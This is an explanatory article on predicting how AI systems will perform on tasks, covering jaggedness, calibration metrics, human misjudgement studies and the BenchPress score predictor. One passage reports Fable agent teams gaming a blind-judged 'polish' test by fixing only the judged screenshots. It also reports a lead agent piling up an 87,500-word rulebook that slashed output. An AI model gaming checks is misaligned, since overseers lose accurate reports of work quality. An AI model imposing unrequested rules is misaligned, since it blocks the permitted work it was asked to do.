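# Predicting how AI systems will perform on particular tasks before deployment

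## What is being predicted, and how predictions are scored

General-purpose AI systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, can attempt almost any task a person can describe. Nobody can test a system on all of these tasks before deployment, so a hospital that wants help with discharge letters, or a firm that wants its invoices entered, has to predict how well the system will do from the evidence available at that point.

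It is hard to predict how AI systems will perform because they are good and bad at surprising things. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the familiar example of a model that solves very hard college mathematics but makes mistakes in basic arithmetic. A person who can do the first can almost always do the second. This trait is usually called jaggedness, after the "jagged technological frontier" that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described in 2023. A jagged system's ability varies widely across tasks that people would judge about equally hard, and sometimes, as with the arithmetic, it fails at an easier task than one it can do.

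A forecaster can predict whether a system's output will be good without predicting the output itself. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which set out a research programme for the field, separates the system's task from the much narrower task of predicting whether the result will be good. For example, someone who commissions a marketing speech may hope that the wording will surprise them, but still want to know beforehand that it will follow the outline and offend nobody. "Good" can mean safe, fast or cheap as well as correct, though most of the literature deals with correctness.

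### Levels and moments

Zhou and colleagues call addition a task and "3 + 5" an instance of that task. A benchmark is a collection of instances, drawn from one or more tasks, with a fixed way of marking the answers. A system's score is usually the percentage of instances it gets right.

The coarsest forecast is of a model's overall score on a test, such as about 72% on a set of science questions. A narrower forecast is of the success rate on one type of task, such as the share of the invoices a firm actually receives that the system will enter correctly. The narrowest is for a single instance, such as whether the system will correctly enter one invoice with a smudged total.

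An aggregate prediction can be calculated from predictions for individual instances, but not the reverse. Someone who has a probability of success for every invoice can average them to get the expected share of successes, but cannot use that share to work out the probability for a particular smudged invoice. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that averaged 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Even a reader who knows that one AIME problem is very easy and another very difficult cannot derive a separate estimate for each from that average.

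The information available to a forecaster depends on when they make the forecast. Before training, they have only the planned amount of computation, amount of data and model size, along with the record of earlier models. The developer wants to know what performance the money will buy. After training and before release, anyone with access can run the model on benchmarks or on samples of the intended work. At this stage, the developer decides whether to release the model and customers decide whether to rely on it. Before a particular use, the forecaster also has the specific instance of the task. An assessor, which is a separate model that learns from a system's past successes and failures, can then estimate the chance of success on that instance. If the estimate is too low, the job can go to a person or another system, which is called selective prediction.

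These predictions come before the system produces an output. A run-time check instead tests an output automatically before anyone uses it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that judging is easier once the output is available. But by then the system has already used the resources needed to produce it, and an agent that deletes files as it works may do damage before there is a finished product to inspect. In *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for assessors, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) do not let assessors see outputs, partly because a judge that reads the answers can be manipulated by them.

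A deployed system is usually a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory, and the same model can do better in one harness than in another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) say in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that the harness can shift a benchmark score by more than five points, and that rerunning the same test can shift it by one to three. A forecast at any level therefore has to specify the harness as well as the model, and it can't be more precise than the score itself.

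### Uneven, unpredictable, unreliable

Suppose an office tests two assistants on equal amounts of six types of work: summaries, translations, letters, date extraction, sums, and scheduling meetings across time zones. The first, Patchy, gets 95% of jobs right on each of the first five types but consistently gets only 20% right on scheduling. The second, Flat, gets 80% right on every type. Its failures are random, so a job it gets wrong may well come out right if run again.

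Patchy averages 82.5% and Flat 80%, so they would look similar on a benchmark made of these six job types. Patchy's performance is jagged, but the office can plan around it. If the office sends the time-zone jobs to a person, Patchy will get 95% of the rest right. Flat will still get only about 80% right if the office holds back a sixth of its jobs, or even half, whatever method it uses to pick them in advance. An office that can accept errors in 5% of jobs can therefore give Patchy five-sixths of the work and Flat none of it, and this would remain true even if Flat improved to 90%. Pacchiardi and colleagues score systems this way, by the share of instances a system can take on while its errors stay within a set tolerance.

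How uneven a system is therefore does not determine how predictable it is. Unevenness is a property of the system, while predictability also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a third assistant gets 80% right on every type, but fails whenever the document contains a table and only then. It would look much like Flat to an office that had not noticed the pattern, but an office that had noticed could predict every failure.

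*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability relative to a family of forecasting methods and a budget of data and computing power. It is the average penalty for error that the best method in the family still incurs within that budget. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. For two of them, a single fact about the journey is enough to forecast the result, either how winding the road is or how foggy the day is. Another two require both facts. For the last two, no simple rule helps, and there may be no pattern to find.

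"Nobody can predict these failures" may therefore mean only that nobody has noticed the tables yet. Running the same instance repeatedly in the same harness can partly test whether failures are due to chance. If the system succeeds in eight of ten runs, at least some of the failure is chance, which no knowledge of the instance will remove. If it fails all ten, there is probably a reason to look for.

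"Unreliable" is the loosest of the three words. In ordinary speech it covers any system you can't depend on for the job at hand, which would include Flat for most office work and Patchy for time zones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a request is reworded or a tool is faulty. Predictability, in the paper's narrower sense, is whether the system's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how much harm failures do. Average accuracy measures none of these. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, it can't distinguish an agent that fails on particular, foreseeable tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

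Their measure of consistency does not distinguish consistent success from consistent failure. If a share *p* of repeated runs on a task succeeds, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². Flat, with *p* at 0.8, scores 0.36, while a system that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1. Predictability has the same limitation. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that a model that never got anything right would top any ranking based only on how well an assessor predicts its results, so they score the model and assessor together.

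### Measures of a good forecast

For single instances a forecast is normally a probability, and it can be good in two quite separate ways.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and what then happens. If an assessor gives each of 100 jobs an 80% chance of success and about 80 succeed, the forecasts are calibrated; if 60 succeed, they are overconfident by 20 points. When the probabilities vary, assessors usually group the jobs by forecast and average the gaps. For example, if 40 of 50 jobs forecast at 90% succeed, the gap is 10 points, and if 30 of another 50 forecast at 60% succeed, there is no gap. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, is then 5 points, or 0.05.

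The other quality is discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. The standard measure is AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher forecast. For example, if two jobs that succeeded had forecasts of 90% and 60%, and two that failed had 70% and 30%, the success had the higher forecast in every pair except 60% and 70%. That is three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair counts as half, as *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) states. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

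AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving all four lowers the highest from 90% to 45% but leaves the AUROC at 0.75. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) warn doctors in *Calibration* that a model may rank patients well and still overstate the risk of every one of them.

The opposite case matters more for AI systems. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of success to each of 100 jobs that Flat is about to do, and 80 succeed. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated because they match the overall success rate, but they don't distinguish the jobs that will succeed from those that will fail. All 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a success and a failure are ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 800/1,600 = 0.5.

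Quoting the average for every job is the best any forecaster can do with Flat, but with Patchy it ignores useful information. The figures below show this for equal numbers of jobs of each type. They include the Brier score, which reflects both qualities at once. It is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over all jobs, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better.

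| System and forecast | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy, 82.5% for every job | 0 | 0.50 | 0.144 |
| Patchy, 95% or 20% according to type | 0 | 0.86 | 0.066 |
| Flat, 80% for every job | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |

Brier scores can be misleading when comparing forecasts for different systems. As Pacchiardi and colleagues note, a forecaster who always gives a system's true success rate *q* will score *q*(1 − *q*). For a system that succeeds 95% of the time, the score is 0.048, which is better than the informed forecast for Patchy, even though the forecaster needs no insight into any single job.

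Both forecasts for Patchy have a calibration error of zero, but only while the mix of work stays the same. If time-zone jobs grow to half of the total, Patchy's success rate drops to 57.5%, and the forecaster who still says 82.5% is 25 points too high. The forecaster who goes by job type is as accurate as before. Van Calster and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where a model built in a hospital where a disease is common will overstate the risk in places where it is less common. Cases unlike the data behind a predictor are called out-of-distribution. Calibration that held for every combination of circumstances would not be affected by such shifts, but Van Calster and colleagues call that goal utopian.

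Forecasts of benchmark scores need a different measure because the outcome is a number rather than a success or a failure. The usual choice is the median absolute error. If someone predicts a model's scores on five benchmarks and misses by 1, 2, 4, 6 and 30 points, the median error is 4 points. The mean is 8.6, mostly because of the 30-point miss. Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the median because it better reflects the typical case, but for a buyer whose work resembles the fifth benchmark, only the 30-point error matters. A four-point error also matters more at high scores. The difference between 50% and 54% hardly matters, but the difference between 95% and 99% is the difference between one failure in 20 and one in 100.

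### Four views

People who study or use AI systems disagree about how well performance can be forecast. Some hold that jaggedness makes performance on a given task impossible to predict, so people or software must check the outputs as they appear. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hold that scores on different benchmarks are so closely correlated that a handful of them predict the rest. Zhou and colleagues rate how much reasoning, knowledge, attention and so on a task instance demands, and use those ratings to predict whether a given system will succeed. Others trust only trials on the task itself, run with the material and harness that will be used in deployment.

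These views conflict less directly than they appear to, because they do not all concern the same level of prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict benchmark scores, Zhou and colleagues predict results on single instances, and a trial on the firm's own invoices gives a success rate for one type of task. Skill at predicting one level may not carry over to another. For example, anyone could forecast Flat's score on a long benchmark to within a point or two without knowing which answers would be wrong.

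## The view that uneven capability makes task performance unpredictable

The case for checking outputs instead of forecasting them starts from jaggedness. At its strongest, it goes like this:

1. Difficulty for an AI system does not follow difficulty for people. A system that succeeds at a hard task may fail at an easier one.
2. People nevertheless judge a system as they would judge a colleague, and assume that whoever can do the hard task can do the easy one. They therefore misjudge where it will fail.
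3. Testing does not solve this, because no list of tested tasks contains the next one, and with a jagged system even a close neighbour of a tested task can turn out differently.
4. So nobody can know before deployment whether the system will succeed at the next task.
5. So safety has to come from checking outputs as they appear.

Steps 1 and 2 have experimental support, most of it from 2023 and 2024. The problem is in step 4, because the fact that people misjudge how a system will perform on a task does not mean that nobody can know.

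### An experiment with 758 consultants

The experiment behind the "jagged frontier" took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) describes how 758 BCG consultants worked with and without GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Each consultant first did a task similar to the experimental one without AI, to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and short training in how to prompt it.

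One group of 385 consultants developed a shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without AI. Human graders scored the answers out of ten. The average score was 4.4 for consultants without AI, 5.7 for those with GPT-4 but not the training, and 5.9 for those with both.

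The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in some interview notes, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 and the training, only 60%. On average, using AI lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points. GPT-4 also made the recommendations more persuasive, including the wrong ones. Graders who did not know the right answer scored the AI-assisted recommendations between 1 and 1.5 points higher out of ten for coherence.

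Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that workers find it hard to know beforehand which side of the frontier a task is on. Their results support this only indirectly, because the experiment measured consultants' finished work, not their predictions of how well GPT-4 would do. A consultant may have had doubts about GPT-4 and used it anyway. The experiment also included only one task outside the frontier, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The 19-point drop therefore shows how much relying on AI hurt performance on a task like that one. It doesn't measure how often consultants meet such tasks.

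The researchers' pretesting is a bigger problem for the argument. Before the experiment, they tried out both sets of tasks and adjusted them several times, until they were satisfied that one set was inside the frontier and the other outside. Unlike the consultants, they knew in advance where GPT-4 would fail, because they had already tried it on these tasks.

### Easy questions and human guesses

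Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) provide the best support for step 1 in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM project. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the geography of cities, science, and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, using features such as the number of carries in a sum, and adjusted the scores to match the failure rates that ordinary people expected.

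The study found almost no area with questions so easy that the models could be trusted to answer them. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and still failed many easy ones. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Early models often gave no usable answer to questions they couldn't handle. Models with more training in following instructions gave plausible wrong answers instead, so users lost a sign that the model had failed.

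But the same study found that every model's success rate fell as human difficulty rose, and the correlation was high nearly everywhere. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues themselves call human difficulty a valuable predictor of correctness. Someone who used it to forecast these models' performance would have done much better than guessing, though they could not have guaranteed that any level of difficulty would be free of errors. Step 1 is therefore right if it means that human difficulty is an imperfect guide, but step 4 needs something close to the claim that it is no guide at all, which is wrong.

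Most users don't have a table of difficulty scores. They try a system on a few things and extrapolate. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* People taking an online survey estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

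For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They changed it more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict which pairs would change someone's estimate, with an AUROC of 0.81.

The researchers then compared BERT's estimates of people's expectations with the performance of eight real models, and the fit was often poor. Survey participants who saw Llama-2 answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a simple sum, which it got wrong. Llama-2 also correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, but then failed on a question with almost the same wording.

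Vafa and colleagues scored this fit from 0 to 1. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. They then modeled a cautious user who acts only when at least 99% sure, which makes a wrong answer count 99 times as much as a right one. On that measure GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. They conclude that stronger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

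That ranking rests on small differences, since the best score under the same rule was only 0.392. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubted the model on the questions it went on to get wrong. It was a little under 0.4 for all eight models, so people would have given each model about a 60% chance of getting these questions right. The scores are still fairly strong evidence for step 2, although they reflect modelled beliefs after a single answer from an unnamed system, and someone who had used one system for months might predict better.

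Misjudgement of this kind can lead users to get more wrong answers from a better model. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. A user impressed by the second gives it all three kinds of question in equal amounts, and a third of the answers are wrong, even though the second model is at least as good as the first on every question. A warning not to use the second model for single-variable calculus would prevent all of those errors without any change to the model.

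### How training produces uneven skill

The causes of jaggedness are easiest to see in a model small enough to examine. In the interactive article *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trains such a model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

Bhatia first invented a language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop for "solved". A sentence in this language lists the 16 squares of the starting board, then the tile that moves at each step, then the full stop. Bhatia generated a million random boards and solved them with a conventional algorithm, which gave a million sentences. A GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, then learned to predict the next symbol in these sentences, and so to choose the next move.

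Before training, most of the model's moves were physically impossible, but after training it solved 99.9% of random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it played exactly the moves the algorithm would have. The test boards were new and the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements, so the model had not memorised the moves.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. The model assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

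The training data explains this. The million starting boards used in training were random, and only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so probably none of the training boards was that close. Every training sentence does pass through a nearly solved board just before it ends, but that board isn't written out as a starting position.

We would expect a human player to show the opposite pattern, and the model's confidence did not indicate the failure. But the failure was regular. Bhatia plotted accuracy against the number of moves a board needs and found that the model was nearly perfect at move counts that were common in the training boards, while its accuracy collapsed at rare ones. Anyone who knew how Bhatia had sampled the boards could have predicted this before testing the model on any easy ones.

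Commercial models learn from far more varied data, which outsiders mostly cannot inspect, so their unevenness is harder to explain. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner suggests several causes, including how easily a computer can verify an answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the attempts immediately, and badly for business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether an answer was right.

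AI performance also depends on whether the relevant context fits into text. A programmer can paste in the code a job depends on. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages grants at a university and has to know which guidance documents are out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Toner also expects AI to do worse where someone is trying to make it fail, and where the work is partly physical.

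Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest that reinforcement learning on verifiable problems may increase jaggedness, and that more or different data in the first stage of training may reduce it. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues suspect that developers' growing collections of training text contain too many sophisticated examples relative to simple ones.

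None of these suggestions is as well supported as what Bhatia showed for a toy model. But if any of them is right, it could also help forecasters. Before running the system, a buyer can tell whether a program could check the answers, or whether much of the information the job requires is known only to a colleague.

### Gaps in the newest models

The models in these studies are old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues left out systems that use tools or reason at length before answering, which the leading systems now do. Some gaps have since closed quickly. Morris and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which people average 64%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%.

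The management professor Ethan Mollick (2026), one of the researchers on the consultant experiment, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He thinks its remaining gaps are in taste, judgement, and noticing that something is wrong, and writes that its jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

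For example, Mollick asked Fable for a website based on a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. AI critics and fact-checkers reviewed the text, and Mollick found no major errors. But he described the first version as accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The site also gave confident explanations of the poems' rhythm and wording that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick had pointed it out.

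In a larger project, teams of Fable agents built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, according to 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report on Mollick's tests. The quality varied, so Mollick told them to stop building and polish what they had. The agents turned "polish" into an exam in which a new version had to beat the old one in a blind vote by AI judges on 12 fixed screenshots. Teams soon fixed only what the screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules. From then on, every new problem led to another rule, and none were removed. After 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and about 87,500 words, and output had dropped from hundreds of worlds a day to around a dozen. Mollick accepts that his vague instruction started the problem.

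This is one expert's account of a few projects, and it gives no failure rates. A more formal test, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found gaps. Six models attempted tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Gaps like these are harder to forecast in one respect, because there is no answer key for judging whether a website is joyless. But Mollick's examples share a tendency to run too long. A research paper he commissioned grew to 182 pages because Fable answered each criticism with more analysis and cut nothing. Anyone who had heard about the paper and the rulebook would expect the next long project to grow too long as well, and could set a length limit at the start.

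### From poor intuition to no forecast at all

The evidence for steps 1 and 2 shows that people forecast AI performance badly when they rely on intuition. Step 4 follows only if no other method does better, and the argument contains no reason to believe that.

Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index to measure how unevenly a model performs across tasks, relative to people. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap the result, *z*, at 3 in either direction. The index is the standard deviation of the *z* values across tasks. On AIME, where the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so its *z* is 1.99. On the visual puzzles, its *z* is −1.02. These two values give an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's *z* values on the same tasks are 2.29 and 0.47, giving an index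 of 0.91.

Two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method. But jaggedness, on this definition, is the mismatch between a system's profile of strengths and weaknesses and the human one, so a model with exactly the human profile would score 0, however uneven that profile was. People who expect the human profile naturally guess wrong about a jagged system. Their mistakes are not evidence that a forecaster who has the system's own profile would also guess wrong. That forecaster would know to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro away from visual puzzles.

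AI models can forecast their own performance, though not yet well. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked a range of models whether they would succeed at given tasks. All were overconfident, and several became more so as they worked through tasks with many steps. Still, most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Beating chance is a modest result, but no model would do so if step 4 were literally true.

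Step 3 is better supported than this might suggest. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined models that estimate the probability of some fact about a person or case without having seen any examples. Their accuracy varied widely between tasks built from the same dataset, and expertise in a subject did not explain the differences. So a model that accurately predicts people's answers to some survey questions may fail on another question in the same survey. The paper concludes that users must validate a model on each prediction task separately.

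The same models' probabilities were still useful despite being badly calibrated, because the models tended to be more accurate when the probabilities were more extreme. That is often enough to decide which answers to set aside. The probabilities are only available with the answer, so they can help someone decide whether to use an output but not whether to ask for it.

Predicting performance on an untested task depends on finding something measurable that links it to tested ones. Insurers, for example, can set prices for drivers they have never seen because age and past accidents help them estimate risk. A task's subject is evidently too crude a link. Experiments are needed to find out whether benchmark scores or ratings of a task's demands work better, since uneven capability alone doesn't settle the question. Defenders of the argument can fairly insist on evidence that each method works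 on tasks that were not used to develop it.

They can also say that a forecast may be right on average even though the system makes too many errors, which is a better reason for checking than unpredictability. An office that knows Flat gets one job in five wrong, at random, has an excellent forecast but still has good reason to check the work.

Checking the output does not remove the need to forecast. Almost all of Mollick's projects had AI critics or judges that found and fixed faults, but none assessed whether the work had become too long or too dull. An automatic check can be as uneven as the system it examines, and human reviewers miss errors too. Anyone who relies on a check has to predict which errors it will catch, so step 5 depends on the kind of forecast that step 4 rules out.

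## The view that a few benchmark scores predict the rest

People misjudge AI systems partly because they expect them to have human strengths and weaknesses. Other AI models make a better comparison. If nearly every model that does well on a science test also does well on a coding test, a forecaster can predict a new model's coding score from its science score without knowing why the scores are related.

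Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a predictor called BenchPress on this idea. They conclude that two numbers per model largely determine its scores on 133 benchmarks, and that BenchPress typically predicts unseen scores to within 4.6 percentage points. Their evidence supports both claims fairly well for published benchmark scores. But an error of that size is too large for many deployment decisions, and the way they counted errors makes some of their other figures look better than they are.

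### How BenchPress fills in missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores from release announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards into a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The benchmarks include tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge, vision and tool use. Developers report different selections of tests, so only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells (23.3%) contain a score, and BenchPress estimates the missing ones.

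The table includes only one version of each model and each benchmark. If a model appeared twice, with different settings for how long it reasons, BenchPress could predict one row by copying the other, which would make the test too easy.

BenchPress first converts each percentage score *s* into its logit, log(*s*/(100 − *s*)). This turns 50% into 0, 90% into 2.2 and 99% into 4.6, so differences near the top of the scale count for more. A rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the failures, is as large in logits as a rise from 50% to 68%. BenchPress then subtracts each benchmark's average and divides by its standard deviation, which puts easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale.

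On that scale, the predicted score *x* of a model on a benchmark is:

*x* = *g* + *a* + *d* + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

Here *g* is the average of all the known scores in the table. The offsets *a* and *d* are the model's average and the benchmark's average, each minus *g*. The numbers *u*₁ and *u*₂ are specific to the model, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ to the benchmark. The products *u*₁*v*₁ and *u*₂*v*₂ make up the "rank-2" correction. Without this correction, the formula would give a strong model the same advantage on every benchmark, even if the model was especially good at, say, coding.

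BenchPress can calculate the averages directly, but it has to fit the *u* and *v* values. It looks for the values that minimise

Σ(actual − predicted)² + λ(Σ*u*² + Σ*v*²)

where the first sum runs over all the known scores, the other two run over all the models' *u* values and all the benchmarks' *v* values, and λ is 0.1. The λ term penalises large corrections, which matters for models with few scores, where a large correction could easily be a response to noise. To find the minimum, BenchPress holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it solves for the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats. It averages the results from ten random starting points.

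Suppose scores on a benchmark average 0.4 in logits, which is about 60%, with a standard deviation of 1. *g* and *d* are zero because the previous step set every benchmark's average to zero. The model is usually 0.8 standard deviations above average, so *a* is 0.8. The two products are 0.3 and −0.5. The prediction is 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.6 standard deviations above the benchmark's average. Converted back to logits, that is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, or 73%. Without the two products, the prediction would have been 77%.

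Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two products because two gave the best predictions of hidden scores when they tried different numbers with a simpler method. Two was still best when they removed the newest 17 models from the table and predicted each one's remaining scores from older models and some of its own scores.

The main pattern in the completed table was general capability. All 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at the top and small models such as Llama 3.2 1B at the bottom. The other pattern separates coding and long documents from web research and competition mathematics. It has little to do with overall strength, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, ranks above GPT-5.5, from April 2026, on it. Strictly, BenchPress uses three numbers per model, the model's average and its two *u* values, which is still very few for 133 benchmarks.

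### How far off the predictions are

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and used BenchPress to predict them from the rest. Over many random splits, the median absolute error was 4.63 points. Models in the table have 31 scores on average, so the predictions used about 15 known scores per model.

Simpler methods did worse. Predicting that every model would score the benchmark's average gave a median error of about 10 points, and adjusting that average for each model's overall strength reduced the error to about 8. Observational scaling laws, a related method designed for nearly complete tables, had a median error of 5.9 points.

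BenchPress did about as well on a larger version of the table from August 2026, with a median error of 4.4 points. Its median error was 2.9 points on two independent collections of scores, HELM and Every Eval Ever. The HELM result is less impressive because simply predicting each benchmark's median score was already accurate to within 4.1 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the same hidden scores, giving it each model's known scores and the results of the five most similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points, lower than BenchPress's, when the names of the models and benchmarks were included, and 4.7 points when labels replaced the names. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had information about what each benchmark tests, or because its training data included some of the published results. The second advantage would disappear for a model released after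 GPT-5.5 was trained.

The medians don't show how much the errors varied between models. Errors for the least predictable model were about 40 times as large as for the most predictable. For 74 of the 84 models, the typical error was under 15% of the true score. BenchPress was more accurate for reasoning models, strong models, models with many known scores, and models that closely resembled another in the table. It was also more accurate when the table included recent models. New kinds of model are therefore especially hard to forecast, although forecasts for them would be especially useful.

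BenchPress can partly identify its own weak predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained small neural networks to estimate the size of each error from the amount of evidence available and the disagreement among prediction methods. Among the fifth of predictions with the smallest estimated errors, the median actual error was 1.8 points.

### Five probes and 27 new models

A developer wants to know how few benchmarks it needs to run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five that best predict the others. They found GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), the Codeforces rating for competitive programming, and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. Predictions from these five had a median error of 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for five cheaper benchmarks.

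These figures are too low as estimates of the probes' error on new data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the probes by trying candidates on the same table they used to measure the error, so the choice partly fits the quirks of that table. They acknowledge this and recommend repeating the search for any new table.

They also counted each probe as a prediction with zero error. If five of a model's 31 scores are probes, the median error over all 31 is about the 40th percentile of errors on the other 26. The 4.6-point figure has neither problem, because it comes from random splits and counts only hidden scores.

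Counting revealed scores as errors of zero matters more in the test on new releases. For each of 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 that November, the researchers fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier. They then revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and predicted the rest. The figures below are the reported median errors in points, which again include the zeros.

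| Scores revealed | Median of 27 models | Grok 3 Beta (21 scores) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79 scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 5.7 |

BenchPress's median error for Grok 3 Beta falls to half a point because ten of the 21 errors are set to zero. The median is the 11th smallest error, which is now the smallest real one, so it doesn't show that BenchPress is typically accurate to half a point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores, so ten zeros make little difference, and the median error is still 5.7 points.

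For a typical model in this test, which had 34 scores, the reported figure is about the 42nd percentile of the real errors when BenchPress is given five scores, and about the 30th when it is given ten. Extra scores do help, but much of the apparent improvement from 4.8 to 2.6 points comes from the extra zeros.

### What a 4.6-point error means in use

Suppose BenchPress forecasts a score of 95% on a benchmark that closely matches the invoices a firm receives. With an error of 4.6 points either way, the true score could be anywhere from 90.4% to 99.6%, which means between 4 and 96 mistakes in a batch of 1,000 invoices. The firm might need only spot checks if there are four mistakes, but someone may have to read every invoice if there are 96.

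Half of all predictions miss by more than this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculated ranges, about 27 points wide, that are meant to contain the true score nine times in ten. A range of that width centred on 95% would reach down to about 81%, a failure rate of nearly one in five.

BenchPress's errors are probably smaller than average for scores near 95%, since it predicts strong models better than weak ones. But they would have to be much smaller to help this firm. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one requires a forecast accurate to within half a point, and rerunning a benchmark can shift the score by more than that.

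Coarser decisions need less precision. If the forecast is 60%, the firm can rule the model out whether the true score is 55% or 65%. BenchPress also put two models in the right order 92% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points. A buyer could therefore use it to draw up a shortlist, and a developer to decide which benchmarks are still worth running.

### A single index of capability

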